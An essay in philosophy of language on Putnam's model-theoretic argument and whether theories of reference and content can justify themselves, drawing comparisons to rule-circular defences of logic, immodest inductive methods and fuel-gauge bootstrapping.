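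Naturalness helps less with names. One person believed that Clover is a horse and Bess is not an animal, and the interpretation that made those beliefs true changed only which objects the names stood for. Naturalness would not rule out that interpretation, because a horse is no less natural than a cow. If he had many other beliefs about Clover, keeping those true would require other changes to the interpretation, some of them unnatural. A causal constraint would rule out the interpretation directly, provided that the cow caused him to use "Clover".

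Button doubts that there must be a single most natural interpretation. Two separate sets of properties might each be enough to describe the whole world, and it is somewhat mysterious how anyone could find out how natural a property is. Schwarz (2019), in *Lewis on magnetism*, adds that the proposal works only if words such as "not" and "every" already have their meanings, so it can't explain how they get those meanings.

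Schwarz also argues that Lewis never held the theory, and offered it only as the best answer on Putnam's terms. In Lewis's other work, words get their meaning from conventions, which depend on what speakers believe and expect. Naturalness would then constrain the contents of thoughts, and affect words only indirectly. Frederique Janssen-Lauret and Fraser MacBride disagree with Schwarz, citing Lewis's letters. Lewis did say in *Putnam's Paradox* that it would be better to begin with thoughts, though he expected this would only move the problem.

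### Can speakers answer without a constraint?

van Fraassen (1997), in *Putnam's Paradox*, thinks that speakers can answer Putnam about their own language without appealing to natural classes. He separates the existence of an interpretation from anyone's ability to pick it out. There are many ways to assign coordinates to the points of a perfectly symmetrical sphere, but nobody can choose one, because no point differs from the others in a way that would let us call it the North Pole. On the Earth we can do it, because we have other ways to identify places.

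Putnam tells his readers to pair a model with the pieces of the world. They can specify such a pairing only if they can describe those pieces, and if they can describe them, they can also say which pairings are wrong. For example, an interpretation of English on which "cat" refers to anything except cats is wrong. A theory can be true on some interpretation without being true. Van Fraassen allows that Putnam's argument applies to anthropologists who have only recordings of an unknown language, but he thinks that nobody is in that position with their own language.

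This is a good answer to the claim that an ideal theory can't be false. It doesn't explain what makes "cat" refer to cats, and van Fraassen doesn't think philosophers should try to. He leaves it to science to investigate how words acquire their uses, and he holds that each stage of a language grows out of the one before. But a reductive theorist also wants to know how the earliest words came to refer, when there was no earlier language for them to grow out of. Van Fraassen accepts that an adequate theory of growth would have to cover those words. If it did, it would give the reductive theorist the explanation they were looking for.

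### Three rejoinders

Lewis, Devitt and Heller say that what matters is whether a suitable relation exists. Price thinks this only moves the problem, because "There is a suitable relation between words and things" is also a sentence, and Putnam can reinterpret it like any other. Price concludes that the realists can't say what would have to hold, since they would need to stand outside all language to say it. He also rejects Heller's comparison. He thinks Putnam has in effect shown that, by the realist's own standards, no statement has a definite truth value, whether or not anyone raises the question.

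This doesn't follow, because the realist's standards for an acceptable interpretation include the constraint, which excludes most of the interpretations that make her sentences true. If the relation holds, her sentence about it has a definite meaning and is true. If no relation fixes reference, her sentence is as indefinite as the rest of her language. Putnam can reinterpret the sentence in either case, so his reinterpretation doesn't show which case is actual.

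Price has a better complaint, that the realists tell us very little about the relation. He compares it to a boot that holds open the door to realism. When we ask what the boot is, they answer that it is the thing wedged in the door. A reductive theorist who wants to explain reference has to say more than that, even if Putnam hasn't refuted her.

David Anderson, whom Devitt discusses, agrees with the realists that in a causal theory causation itself, not a sentence about it, would fix reference, and he thinks Putnam never denied this. On his reading, Putnam's argument is a reductio of realism, which the realist can block only with a substantive and plausible theory of reference. Putnam doubted that there could be one, because he thought that nothing in the physical world singles out one part of an event's total cause as "the cause", and that people do so according to their interests.

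Devitt finds this reading of Putnam strange, but he takes the doubt about causation seriously. He still thinks there is some basis in nature for distinguishing the way Nana is connected to "Nana" from the way Fido is, though he admits that he has nothing interesting to say in support of this. He adds that if Putnam were right, his doubt would also undermine causal explanations in psychology, economics and history. This makes it unlikely that the doubt is fatal. But it doesn't supply a causal theory of reference, and Devitt concedes that nobody has one that explains why "Nana" refers to a cat and not to a part of one. On Anderson's reading, the realists' reply is correct but incomplete, and the dispute returns to whether any of the reductive theories works.

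Susanszky (2026), in *Model-Theoretic Arguments in Philosophy*, argues that most philosophers have mistaken the target of Putnam's argument. The real target, on Susanszky's reading, was epistemic structural realism, the view that, beyond what we observe, we can know only the world's structure. Susanszky concludes that the argument succeeds against this view and that Lewis's and Devitt's objections fail.

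This opponent would be in more trouble because she can't appeal to causation itself. All she claims to know about causation is its structure, and a permuted relation has the same structure. Lewis noted that M. H. A. Newman had anticipated Putnam's argument in 1928, in a paper on Bertrand Russell's causal theory of perception, and Russell had held a view like hers. But a theorist who thinks we know more than structure, as Devitt does, can accept Susanszky's conclusion without giving up her reply.

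### Determination without validation

Lewis, Devitt and Heller reply to Putnam that if some relation fixes reference, the word "causes" can refer to causation without anyone having shown that it does. Their reply shows that Putnam hasn't ruled out such a relation, but not that one exists.

Validation is a different matter. Two communities of philosophers might both accept the sentence "Reference depends on causes", though "causes" refers to causation in the first community and to regular succession in the second, because that is what the second community's use of the word happens to be connected with. The second community has then stated a different theory, which may be false. But its members could check every sentence they accept and find nothing wrong, since they would describe their own words in the same terms as the first community does.

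Lewis thought Putnam's conclusion was obviously false, so he was confident that some constraint fixes reference, whether or not anyone can discover it. This is a reason to think one of the possible theories is true, but it isn't evidence for a causal theory over a theory of natural classes. Each community could use it to defend its own theory.

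## Can a theory of reference fail its own test?

The two communities that mean different things by "causes" can't discover the difference by checking the sentences they accept. They could try a more direct test, because every theory of reference applies to the word "refers". If reference is some relation R, then "refers" must stand in that relation to R itself.

### Three relations and one test

Imagine a fishing village where most people call whales fish, although the few zoologists who live there don't. Three theorists each identify reference in the village with a different relation:

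- R*: a word stands in R* to whatever usually prompts people to say it.
- R**: a word stands in R** to whatever the local experts on the subject apply it to.
- N: a word stands in N to whatever was nearest when someone first wrote it down.

Herring and whales both prompt people to say "fish", so the word stands in R* to both. The zoologists apply it to herring but not to whales, so it stands in R** to herring but not to whales. Someone first wrote it down beside the harbour wall, so it stands in N to the wall.

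The villagers mostly say "refers" when they are teaching children to talk. A mother notices that herring make people say "fish", and tells her son that "fish" refers to herring. Cases of R* are therefore what usually prompt "refers", so "refers" stands in R* to R*. The two linguists in the village instead apply "refers" to a word and a thing when the experts on that subject apply the word to the thing. Since they are the local experts on language, "refers" stands in R** to R**. But "refers" stands in N to an inkwell rather than to N, because a clerk first wrote the word next to an inkwell.

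| Relation | What "fish" stands in it to | What "refers" stands in it to | Does it pass? |
|---|---|---|---|
| R* (usual prompt) | fish and whales | R* | yes |
| R** (expert use) | fish only | R** | yes |
| N (first written down near) | the harbour wall | an inkwell | no |

N fails the test, but R* and R** both pass it on the same facts about the same village. They can't both be reference, because they differ over whales. The test allows either one to be reference, much as the truth-teller ("This sentence is true") can consistently be true or false.

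### Talking at cross-purposes

Price gave the general argument in reply to Diego Lawler and Eleonora Orlando, who see "reference" as a theoretical term like "light". Some physicists thought light was a particle and others thought it was a wave, and Lawler and Orlando hold that only evidence can decide between such theories. Price answers that the physicists contradicted one another, but theorists of reference may not be contradicting one another. If one theorist claims that "refers" refers to the relation R*, she means that "refers" stands in R* to R*. If her rival claims that it refers to R**, he means that "refers" stands in R** to R**, and the two claims can both be true.

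If each interprets the other in their own terms, both will think they have a dispute, but not the same one. She takes reference to be R*, so she thinks they disagree about whether "refers" stands in R* to R* or to R**. He takes it to be R**, so he thinks they disagree about whether "refers" stands in R** to R* or to R**. Agreeing that "refers" must refer to whichever relation attracts it, as Lewis thought natural properties attract other words, would not help. Price points out that R* may attract the word by the standard of R*, and R** by the standard of R**.

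This shows that neither theorist can refute the other just by applying her own theory, but they may still have a real disagreement. They speak the same language, so if reference in that language is R*, her rival's word "refers" refers to R*, whatever he believes about it, and his claim is false. They talk past each other only if each person's theory settles what that person's words mean, and a reductive theorist has no reason to accept that. One of them may be wrong, although they can't use the test to find out which.

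### Can a theorist suppose that her theory fails?

Price also thinks the test is defective because a theorist can't make sense of failing it. Chemists found out that "phlogiston" doesn't refer to anything, and a reductive theorist should presumably allow that this could turn out to be true of any word, including "refers". In his 2004 paper, Price called this a commitment to "the empirical contingency of semantic relations". Lawler and Orlando see no difficulty in this commitment, since words might have stood in other relations to things, or in none if there had been no people. Price replies that he is concerned with what scientists might discover about the actual world. Discovering that "refers" doesn't refer would mean discovering that it lacks a certain property, but if "refers" doesn't refer, there is no such property for it to lack.

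The same thing happens with the theorist's own term. Suppose "R" doesn't stand in R to R. By her own standard, "R" then doesn't refer to R, so her supposition wasn't about R. Price concludes that if failing the test makes no sense, passing it isn't much of an achievement.

Yet N does fail. If reference is N, then the words "nearest" and "wrote" refer to whatever was nearby when someone first wrote them down, and the sentence "Reference is N" doesn't state the theory N's supporter had in mind. But we understood that sentence, and it did state her theory, so reference is not N. This is an indirect argument, like the one against the verification principle. It assumes only that we are not completely wrong about what our words refer to.

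Price is right that N's supporter can't both report the failure as a discovery and go on accepting N. She has to give N up, and can then describe what went wrong in words that refer in some other way.

The same goes for his university notice, Policy 22, which can't make itself official by carrying the seal it requires. If the printer had left the seal off and the notice were still official, its rule would hold, and by that rule the notice would not be official. So an unsealed Policy 22 can't be official, which shows that a rule of this kind can disqualify itself even though it can't certify itself.

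### Defining reference by its role

Since self-application rules out neither R* nor R**, a theorist might turn to a method that philosophers have used to find out what many other things are. *Troubles with the Canberra Plan* (Raatikainen, 2020) divides the method into three steps, which pain can illustrate. The first step is to collect what people take to be true of pain, for instance that injuries cause it and that it makes people wince. The second is to remove the word "pain" and write "There is something that injuries cause and that makes people wince". This is called a Ramsey sentence, after Frank Ramsey, and it describes a role without naming what fills it. In the third step, scientists look for whatever fills the role. If that turns out to be a certain state of the brain, then pain is that state.

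David Lewis and David Armstrong independently argued in the 1960s that mental states are physical states because they fill roles of this kind. Other philosophers, many linked to the Australian National University, later extended the method to other subjects. Price and O'Leary-Hawthorne named it the Canberra Plan as a criticism. They thought it missed the variety of ordinary language, much as people complain that Canberra, a planned city, lacks variety.

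To apply the method to reference, we would collect what people take to be true of it, such as that "horse" refers to horses and that people can use a word to talk about what it refers to. We would then look for a relation that fits all of this. If R* and R** both fit well enough, the method gives us no way to choose between them. According to Raatikainen, Lewis held in 1970 that a term refers to nothing if more than one thing fills its role, and later allowed that its reference is then indeterminate. So "reference" would refer to nothing on his earlier view and be indeterminate between R* and R** on his later one.

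Price finds a deeper problem in the idea of filling a role. Pain's role is causal, and a brain state fills it by being what injuries cause. But philosophers also want to apply the method to things that may have no causes or effects, such as numbers. For these they need another account of filling a role, and the obvious one is that a thing fills the role if the theory refers to it. In the case of reference, the last step then becomes "Reference is whatever the theory of reference refers to". If "refers to" means R*, the answer is R*, and if it means R**, the answer is R**. The formula therefore has too many solutions, like his equation x = 2x/2. Price compares this to trying keys in a lock when the standard for fitting changes with each key.

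A reductive theorist could define reference by its causal role. She might say, as Devitt does, that reference is whatever relation explains what people do, such as stroking the cat they are thinking about. This formula uses "explains" rather than "refers". Price accepts that his argument doesn't affect the causal version of the method, although he expects the problem to return when someone applies the method to causation itself. Putnam would call Devitt's formula "just more theory", but that objection doesn't settle whether the relation holds.

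In his later reply to Lawler and Orlando, Price describes a similar way out. A theorist can ask whether there are semantic relations, instead of whether "refers" refers to anything, and Price doesn't claim that this question is circular. But use-first theorists propose to explain talk of reference without assuming that "refers" stands for a relation. Price thinks she must show that they are wrong to establish that there is something to investigate, and that this forces her back to asking what "refers" refers to. The demand to refute them is fair if her only reason to believe in reference is that people have a word for it, but Devitt has other reasons.

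### Four things a reduction might achieve

Whether the circularity matters depends on why someone says that reference is whatever the theory of reference refers to. Price considers four possible aims.

She might be teaching the word "refers" to a novice. This fails because a novice can't follow an explanation that contains the word he is trying to learn. But the failure is harmless, since the Ramsey sentence could teach him the word without the last step.

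A theorist might want to be able to say everything she wants about reference without using the word. The Ramsey sentence lets her do this, but the last step brings the word back.

A third aim is to remove a mystery. Pain can seem not to belong in the physical world. A philosopher can argue that it does, on the ground that every term in good standing refers to something physical. She can't use this argument to show that reference belongs in the physical world, because in using it she already assumes that reference does.

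Finally, she might only want to identify what the term refers to. This aim survives, because if a reduction of pain specifies what "pain" refers to, it already relies on the notion of reference, and a reduction of reference relies on nothing more. Price thinks this reading best suits Lewis, Devitt and Heller.

This leaves reductive theorists with much less than they hoped for. They wanted to remove the mystery from notions like reference, and on Price's account their method can do this for every notion except the one it uses. They could reply that explanation has to stop somewhere and may as well stop there. Price accepts that this reply is coherent but considers it a serious retreat.

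He adds that the theorist could not know she had identified the right relation. To confirm that reference is Q, she would have to check that "reference" refers to Q, which would require already knowing what reference is. This seems too strong. People know that "horse" refers to horses without knowing what reference consists in, so she can check whether Q connects "horse" with horses. Many such checks could give her good evidence for Q before she considers the word "reference".

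### A replacement for reference

Devitt treats the existence of reference as an empirical question, so he needs to explain what it would mean to discover that there is none. He answered Boghossian that the denier can use terms from a replacement theory. Stich had already suggested one such term, "B-state", to replace "belief". Price applies this to reference by supposing that scientists replace it with some natural relation, which he calls reference*. This is not the relation that connects "cat" with dogs in Devitt's later example. The scientists could then report that "reference" doesn't refer* to anything, much as we report that "phlogiston" doesn't refer to anything.

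Price has two objections. First, the proposal gives up the project of finding out what our words refer to, because if there is no reference, they refer to nothing. Second, the old question returns in a new form, as whether "reference*" refers* to reference*. This matters in a way that whether the word "love" loves anything does not, because nobody judges words by what they love, whereas the new theorists count a word as defective if it doesn't refer* to something. So they can't suppose that "reference*" is defective, just as the old theorists couldn't suppose this of "reference".

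The first objection is correct, but it doesn't count against Devitt, who isn't recommending the replacement. He thinks that reference exists, and needs only to show that people could coherently discover otherwise. The second objection shows that nobody can test a standard by relying on that same standard, but every standard might still be testable against another. A laboratory can check its old one-kilogram weight against a new one, and later check the new one against a third. The new standard could also disqualify itself, as N does. If "reference*" referred* to an inkwell, its supporters would have to look for another replacement.

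### Is there one relation to find?

Stich doubts the assumption, shared by the theorists discussed so far, that exactly one relation is the right answer. He says a theory of reference might aim to describe either the idea of reference behind people's everyday judgements or a relation that proves useful in science.

Cohnitz (2007), in *What is Wrong with Arguments from Reference?*, describes Stich's attempt to study the everyday idea of reference. Stich told people what Democritus said about atoms, or what Mendel said about genes, and what modern scientists say about them, then asked whether the earlier thinker was referring to the same things as the scientists. People agreed so little that he dropped the project after about a hundred responses and concluded that there are probably no shared principles behind such judgements.

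Stich doesn't expect the sciences to give a single answer either. He thinks different branches of cognitive science use different notions of representation, and that the same may be true of reference. Linguists, psychologists and historians of science might each find a different relation useful, and it would make no sense to ask which relation was the real one.

The theories of reference that philosophers defend differ on whether "phlogiston" refers to anything. On a description theory, a scientific term refers to whatever fits most of the claims of the theory that introduced it. Nothing fits what the old chemists believed about phlogiston, so "phlogiston" refers to nothing. On a causal-historical theory, someone introduces a term while in causal contact with a thing, and other people pick the term up from one another. The term can still refer to that thing even if their beliefs about it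 are mostly wrong. On that theory, Stich says, it is unclear why we shouldn't conclude that phlogiston exists and is what we now call oxygen.

We can apply both theories to the word "reference". On the description theory, the word refers to whichever relation best fits what people believe about reference, if any fits well enough. On the causal-historical theory, it refers to whichever relation people were in contact with when the word came into use, however little they understood that relation. The description theory passes its own test if it fits people's beliefs about reference best. The causal-historical theory passes if the relation behind the original use was a causal-historical one. Both theories could pass, which would put them in the same position as R* and R**.

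Stich's survey is weak evidence that reference is indeterminate in general, because it was a small pilot study and he asked about terms from badly mistaken theories, where we would expect disagreement. Nobody disagrees about whether "horse" refers to horses. If several relations coincide in such easy cases and differ only in hard ones, "refers" is vague in the way that "bald" is. It could be determinate that "fish" refers to herring even if there were no fact about whether reference is R* or R**.

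### Is there an outside check?

Bishop and Stich (1998), in *The Flight to Reference*, propose a further test. Whatever reference is, it must satisfy every sentence of this form:

Something is a fish if and only if "fish" refers to it.

Bishop and Stich argue that at most one of the rival relations can satisfy all such sentences, and that nobody has shown that their preferred relation does. They are objecting to the use of theories of reference to settle what exists. Some philosophers use a description theory to argue that "belief" refers to nothing, and conclude that there are no beliefs. William Lycan favours a causal-historical theory, on which "belief" probably does refer to something. Bishop and Stich object that neither side can draw a conclusion about beliefs from a claim about the word "belief" without first showing that its favoured relation passes the test.

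Cohnitz replies that we could come to trust a theory by checking it on easy words, then use it to decide the hard ones. Michael Bishop answers that checking the easy ones requires another way to find out what exists, so we could settle few questions by appealing to reference. This may limit what one can prove with a theory of reference, but it suits a theorist who is trying to find the right one, because she wants easy cases she can settle without it. Zoologists learned that whales are not fish by examining whales, without relying on a theory of reference. Since "fish" stands in R* to whales, R* appears to fail.

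A supporter of R* can reply that if R* is reference, "fish" refers to whales, so "Whales are fish" is true, she should accept it, and R* passes the test by her own standards. But she must then say that zoologists, who know more about whales than anyone else, are wrong to deny that whales are fish. The simple causal theory has an even stranger result for Neil, who called a cow a horse at night. On that theory his remark was true, and he made his mistake the next morning, when he saw the cow properly and withdrew the remark.

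Ryder (2009), in *Problems of representation II*, sets a general requirement that a theory of content should not imply that we are usually radically mistaken about the contents of our own or other people's mental states. He compares a theory of water that implies that nothing we call water is water. Unless its author could explain our error, we would accuse her of "changing the subject". Simple theories of information violate this requirement. A perception caused by a tuba carries the information that a brass instrument is present, but someone who has never heard of brass instruments isn't thinking about them. Ryder notes that any theory can escape by rejecting the requirement, even the theory that all our mental states have the content that Bozo is a clown. But if the theorist can't explain the error, we should conclude that her theory is false or about something else.

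The requirement is only partly an outside check. It relies on people's judgements about what they are thinking, and Neil's judgements would still be right if we swapped all his horse thoughts with his cow thoughts. Used this way, the requirement is another form of self-application. It works better as a check when it relies on judgements about other things, such as the cow that Neil sees in daylight. These judgements have contents too, but he makes them by looking at the animal, without consulting any opinion about what "horse" refers to.

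Even then, the requirement rules out only radical error, so it doesn't decide between R* and R**, which give the same result for herring but not for whales. The choice might depend on how the villagers would respond to learning more. If they stopped calling whales fish once the zoologists had explained how whales breathe and feed their young, that would count against R*. If they listened and went on as before, "fish" may refer in their language to anything that swims in the sea, in which case the zoologists would be using the word in a different sense.

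## What support can a theory of content give itself?

R* and R** both pass their own tests, so passing can't be strong evidence for either, though it might still be some evidence. Logicians and epistemologists have long studied attempts to defend a rule by using it, or to check an instrument with that same instrument. These cases are easier to judge than reference, because we mostly agree on which rules and instruments are good.

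### Using a rule to justify the rule

Modus ponens is the rule that lets us infer q from p and "if p, then q". If someone asks why we should trust it, we can appeal to the meaning of "if". If p and "if p, then q" are both true, then q is true. Suppose they are both true. Then q is true. But this last step is itself an instance of modus ponens.

In *Knowledge of Logic*, Boghossian (2001) distinguishes grossly circular arguments, which have their conclusion among their premises, from rule-circular arguments, which support a rule by reasoning in accordance with it. The defence of modus ponens is only rule-circular. The validity of modus ponens is not one of its premises, but reaching the conclusion requires using the rule.

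W. V. Quine and Gilbert Harman rejected rule-circular support for logic, and Quine wanted to justify logic by experience instead. Scientists would compare packages, each consisting of a theory and a logic, and keep the one that best predicts their observations. Boghossian replies that they would need logic to compare the packages. For instance, they would have to reason that the best package is the one that predicts some observation O, that this package predicts O, and that it is therefore the best. So if rule-circular support is worthless, nothing justifies the basic rules of logic, and Boghossian argues that nobody is then entitled to use them. But a sceptic who concludes this has used those rules to reach the conclusion, so the conclusion is unjustified too.

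Boghossian therefore accepts some rule-circular arguments, although they can't persuade anyone who doubts the rule. Michael Dummett had thought such arguments might still satisfy a philosopher who accepts the rule and wants to know why it is valid. According to *To Explain Deduction* (2017), Dummett's deepest question about deduction was how it can be legitimate and also give us knowledge. But Boghossian doesn't see what it would mean to explain why a law of logic is true. He concludes that a person can have a good reason for a belief even if that reason would never persuade a sceptic, and he thinks our reasons for believing in other minds are like this.

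### Bad rules that pass

In 1960 the logician Arthur Prior invented the connective "tonk", which has two rules. We may infer "A tonk B" from any sentence A, and we may infer B from "A tonk B". With these rules, any sentence follows from any other. For example, snow is white, so snow is white tonk the moon is cheese, so the moon is cheese.

Yet someone who reasons with "tonk" can defend the first rule in much the way that we defended modus ponens. Boghossian credits the example to Wright. She assumes that "P tonk Q" is true if and only if "P" is true tonk "Q" is true, and argues as follows:

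1. Suppose that P.
2. Then "P" is true.
3. So "P" is true tonk "Q" is true (by the first rule for "tonk").
4. So "P tonk Q" is true (by her assumption).
5. So P tonk Q.

She has shown that if P, then P tonk Q. Replacing "tonk" with "or" throughout gives an unobjectionable argument for inferring "P or Q" from P, so the form of the argument doesn't distinguish the good rule from the bad one.

Rules about evidence have the same problem. Most of us expect the future to resemble the past, and we might defend this by saying it has usually worked. A counter-inductivist expects the opposite of what has happened so far. Her predictions have nearly always been wrong, which by her own rule is a reason to expect the next one to be right.

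In 2001 Boghossian proposed accepting a rule-circular argument only if the rule helps to give a word its meaning. He thinks "if" means what it does because we make certain inferences with it, including modus ponens. Without those inferences, nobody could have a thought containing "if", or ask whether modus ponens is valid. He concludes that we are entitled to use the rule before we have any argument for it. The rules for "tonk" let us infer "A tonk B" from A, and B from "A tonk B". They don't give "tonk" a meaning, because if A is true and B is false, the first rule requires "A tonk B" to be true and the second requires it to be false.

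Boghossian later decided that this condition was too weak. In his half of Boghossian and Williamson's *Blind Reasoning*, he imagines a theorist who thinks water is composed of some other stuff, which is composed of H2O. The theorist calls this stuff "aqua" and lays down two rules, that water is aqua and that aqua is H2O. These rules may never lead from truth to falsehood, but nobody can find out that water is H2O by introducing a word. Boghossian thinks the concept is defective because only people who already believe the theory can have it. The theorist should have said "If there is such stuff, call it aqua", which leaves people free to doubt that there is any. We can't introduce our most basic word for "if" in this cautious way, because we would need the word to do it. Boghossian therefore thinks nobody can blame us for using it without the precaution.

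### Methods that recommend themselves

Lewis asked a similar question about learning from experience in *Immodest Inductive Methods* (1971). An inductive method is a systematic way of letting evidence determine how strongly to believe things. We can use such a method to estimate how accurate inductive methods are, including the one we are using. Lewis calls a method immodest if, by its own estimate, it is at least as accurate as any of its rivals. He compares the situation to one in which every consumer magazine ranks consumer magazines, so nobody can choose a ranking to trust without already having chosen a magazine.

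Immodesty is easy to achieve. Lewis borrows the example of a fortune-teller who wants to know whether crystal-gazing is reliable, looks into her crystal ball, and sees the answer "Yes". But anyone who trusts a method that isn't immodest should accept its estimate that some rival is more accurate, and switch to the rival. Lewis concludes that immodesty is necessary but not sufficient for a method to deserve trust.

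He then tried the test on a family of methods that Carnap had studied. Suppose an urn contains only red and white balls, and three of the first four we draw are red. To estimate the chance that the next is red, we add λ imaginary balls, half red and half white, to the four we drew. If λ is 2, the estimate is 4/6. If λ is 0, it is 3/4. The larger λ is, the more evidence it takes to move the estimate away from even chances.

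Using Carnap's measure of accuracy, Lewis proved that exactly one method in the family is immodest for any given sample. If all the balls so far have been the same colour, it is the method with λ = 0. Someone who has drawn a single red ball should then be certain that the next will be red, which Lewis thought clearly unreasonable. He preferred to blame the measure of accuracy. Stephen Spielman suggested that estimates of accuracy should ignore circumstances that the evidence has already ruled out. Lewis (1974) reports in *Spielman and Lewis on Inductive Immodesty* that every method in the family is then immodest, whatever the evidence, so testing for immodesty excludes none of them.

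### The fuel gauge

Jonathan Vogel described a related case in 2000, which Titelbaum retells in *Tell Me You Love Me*. Roxanne relies on her car's fuel gauge, which is reliable, though she has no reason to think so. When it reads "full", she believes that the tank is full and notes that the gauge was right. After many days of this, she concludes that the gauge is reliable.

Epistemologists call Roxanne's procedure bootstrapping. It differs from building content out of simpler practices, and from Brandom's expressive bootstrapping. A child who starts with a few words and uses them to learn others gains a new ability, whether or not anyone has evidence of it. Roxanne wants evidence that her gauge is reliable, and she ends with none that she didn't have at the start. If the needle had been stuck at "full", she would still have recorded a perfect score. Titelbaum calls such a procedure a no-lose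 investigation. Checking the tank with a dipstick could have shown that the gauge was wrong.

Vogel was arguing against reliabilism, the view that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it. On that view, Roxanne's beliefs about the tank are justified, and her conclusion seems to be justified too. *Does Suppositional Reasoning Solve the Bootstrapping Problem?* discusses Stewart Cohen's version, which concerns colour vision. A card looks red, so I conclude that it is red, and therefore that it is the colour it looks. After enough cards, I conclude that my colour vision is reliable.

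Roxanne can check her fuel gauge with a dipstick, but nobody can check perception as a whole without perceiving something. Wright's *Frictional Coherentism* (2011) sets out the resulting dilemma. If a source gives us knowledge only when we already know that it is reliable, it is hard to see how we could begin to acquire knowledge from it. If we don't need to know this, bootstrapping seems to be allowed.

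Barnett thinks that Roxanne went wrong on the first day. If she had no reason to trust the gauge, she shouldn't have relied on it for anything, including judging its own reliability. Douven and Kelp (2013) argue in *Proper bootstrapping* that a blanket ban on this type of reasoning is unwarranted, and that fairly modest restrictions would exclude the bad cases. One sensible restriction is that a check must be able to count against what it checks.

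### What carries over to theories of content

A theorist who writes "Reference is R" relies on her words having content, as a chemist does when she writes about chemistry. Neither needs a premise about what gives words their content, just as someone can use modus ponens without first believing that it is valid.

Suppose a theorist holds that reference is the relation R, and argues that her theory is right because "R" refers to R. She adds that "R" refers to R because it stands in R to R. This second claim follows only if reference is R, which is her theory. As a proof, the argument is grossly circular.

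Applying a theory of content to itself has some value as a check, because the theory can fail. Roxanne's gauge could not have failed her test, but the relation N, which made "refers" refer to an inkwell, did fail. How much a theory gains by passing depends on how many of its rivals also pass. If a fully general theory fails, its supporters have to give it up, just as people who trust a method have to give it up if, by its own estimates, a rival is more accurate. Failure does less damage to a less general theory. Rupert's covers only representations of natural kinds, so if it didn't apply to most of the words that state it, it would be incomplete, not false.

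Boghossian's way of excluding "tonk" does not much help a theorist of content, because it relies on a theory of what gives "if" its meaning. Ciecierski and Grabarczyk (2019) note in *Meaning, Content and Reference* that such theories are themselves accused of circularity, because inference is difficult to explain without using the notion of meaning.

She could instead ask which claims people must accept to have the concept of reference. "'Horse' refers to horses" is a good candidate, since someone who rejected every claim of this kind would probably not understand "refers". "Reference is R*" is not, because people who reject it still understand it. If the theorist made accepting that claim a condition for having her concept, the concept would be defective in the same way as "aqua", and she would have settled by definition what she was trying to find out.

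### Evidence from outside the theory

A theory of content needs an independent check, like the dipstick Roxanne could use to test her fuel gauge. The best candidates are successful predictions in psychology, agreement between rival theories, and the explanation of mistakes.

Suppose a psychologist predicts that Neil will open the cupboard because he wants wine and believes that there is some inside. The prediction depends on the contents of his belief and desire, but we can describe the cupboard door opening without mentioning content. Physicists likewise use claims about electrons to predict the position of a needle on a dial. So, as Devitt thinks, successful predictions of this sort can support, without circularity, the claim that people have beliefs with particular contents. Psychologists' data often do depend on assumptions about content. If volunteers press a button when they see a face,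 the psychologist assumes that they understood the instructions, but she doesn't assume any theory of what gives the instructions their content.

It is harder to use predictions to decide between theories. Suppose a villager who calls whales fish, and believes that fish makes her ill, refuses an offer of whale meat. If "fish" refers to whatever prompts her to use the word (R*), she refuses because she rightly thinks that whale is what she calls fish. If it refers to what zoologists call fish (R**), she refuses because she wrongly thinks that whales are fish. Each theory can explain her refusal, given a suitable account of her other beliefs.

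Agreement between independent methods is often good evidence. Archaeologists can date an object from historical records or by measuring radiocarbon, and they use each method to check and calibrate the other. The results could have differed, because the rate at which carbon decays doesn't depend on what scribes wrote down. Theories of reference also agree about what "horse" refers to, but this is weaker evidence, since philosophers would have discarded any theory that got "horse" wrong. Agreement would be stronger evidence if causal, functional and best-fit theories assigned the same content to some newly discovered signal in an animal's brain. The long dispute about what the frog represents suggests that they often wouldn't. We can describe such agreement without assuming that any of the theories is true, though we have to mention contents to do so. But it would support the content they agreed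 on, not one theory over another.

Explaining mistakes is a better way to separate theories of content, since they differ most over what counts as a mistake. A good account of a fuel gauge lets us predict when it will misread, for instance when the car is on a slope. A good theory of content should similarly explain why Neil confuses cows with horses in the dark but not at noon. But it is hard to describe the evidence neutrally, because calling his remark a mistake already assumes a view of what "horse" refers to. We could report only that he said "horse", walked closer, said "cow" and put away the bridle, but we would still have to decide whether the second remark corrects the first. A theorist can point out that Neil was nearer the animal and had more light when he said "cow", which are natural facts. These facts matter only if "horse" refers to a kind of animal and not to how an animal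 looks in the dark. Most theorists would grant that assumption, so it doesn't favour one theory over the others.

### Does content need an independent foundation?

All of this evidence involves some content, as would any evidence that anyone could state. If a theory could be justified only by evidence without content, chemistry would be unjustified too. The demand for an independent foundation is more reasonable as a demand that content be explained by something that doesn't presuppose it.

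One reply to that demand is that every inquiry starts from something it doesn't reduce. Set theorists state axioms for membership without defining it in more basic terms. Physicists treat electric charge as basic and study its laws. Content seems at least as hard to avoid, since anyone who asks what it rests on is asking a question with content. *Rule-Following without Reasons* (Wright 2007) attributes to Wittgenstein the view that talk of rules and meanings needs no support from philosophers. On this view, philosophers should remove misunderstandings, such as the picture of a rule as rails that already run through every future case, and put nothing in their place.

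Wright wonders whether Wittgenstein had any sound theoretical basis for stopping there. If the community's agreement settles what a rule requires, the whole community can't be wrong about it. If something independent of everyone's reactions settles it, we need to know what that is and how people keep track of it. Wittgenstein rejected both answers and offered no other. In *Meaning and Justification*, Schechter and Enoch (2006) are similarly dissatisfied with a quick defence of modus ponens. Justification has to end somewhere, and a basic rule of inference seems a plausible place, but they don't think this is enough.

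The comparison with logic also proves less than it seems to. Boghossian notes that a person can reason with "if" without having the concept of validity. In the same way, a child can think about horses without having the concept of content. We can't avoid having thoughts with content, but that doesn't entitle us to any particular opinion about what content is. We would also lose little by refusing to let a theory of content support itself. If nothing justified modus ponens, most of our other beliefs would be in doubt, but we can know a great deal about horses without any theory of content.

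There are also reasons to think that content is a worse place to stop explaining than charge. Charge is a property of the particles that make up ordinary matter everywhere, whereas content, as far as anyone knows, appeared late and only in the few places with animals or things that animals had made. When a property appears only where matter is arranged in special ways, we expect the arrangement to explain it, as we do with digestion. A primitivist can answer that content depends on the arrangement of matter in a way that nobody can state, but this leaves the dependence unexplained.

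Content also creates puzzles that charge doesn't. In *Blind Rule-Following* (2012), Boghossian describes a man who answers every email as soon as he receives it. The natural account is that he has accepted a rule, perhaps by forming a general intention, and that this is his reason for replying. Boghossian accepts this account of the email case, but argues that the most basic rule-following can't consist in an intention or any other state with content.

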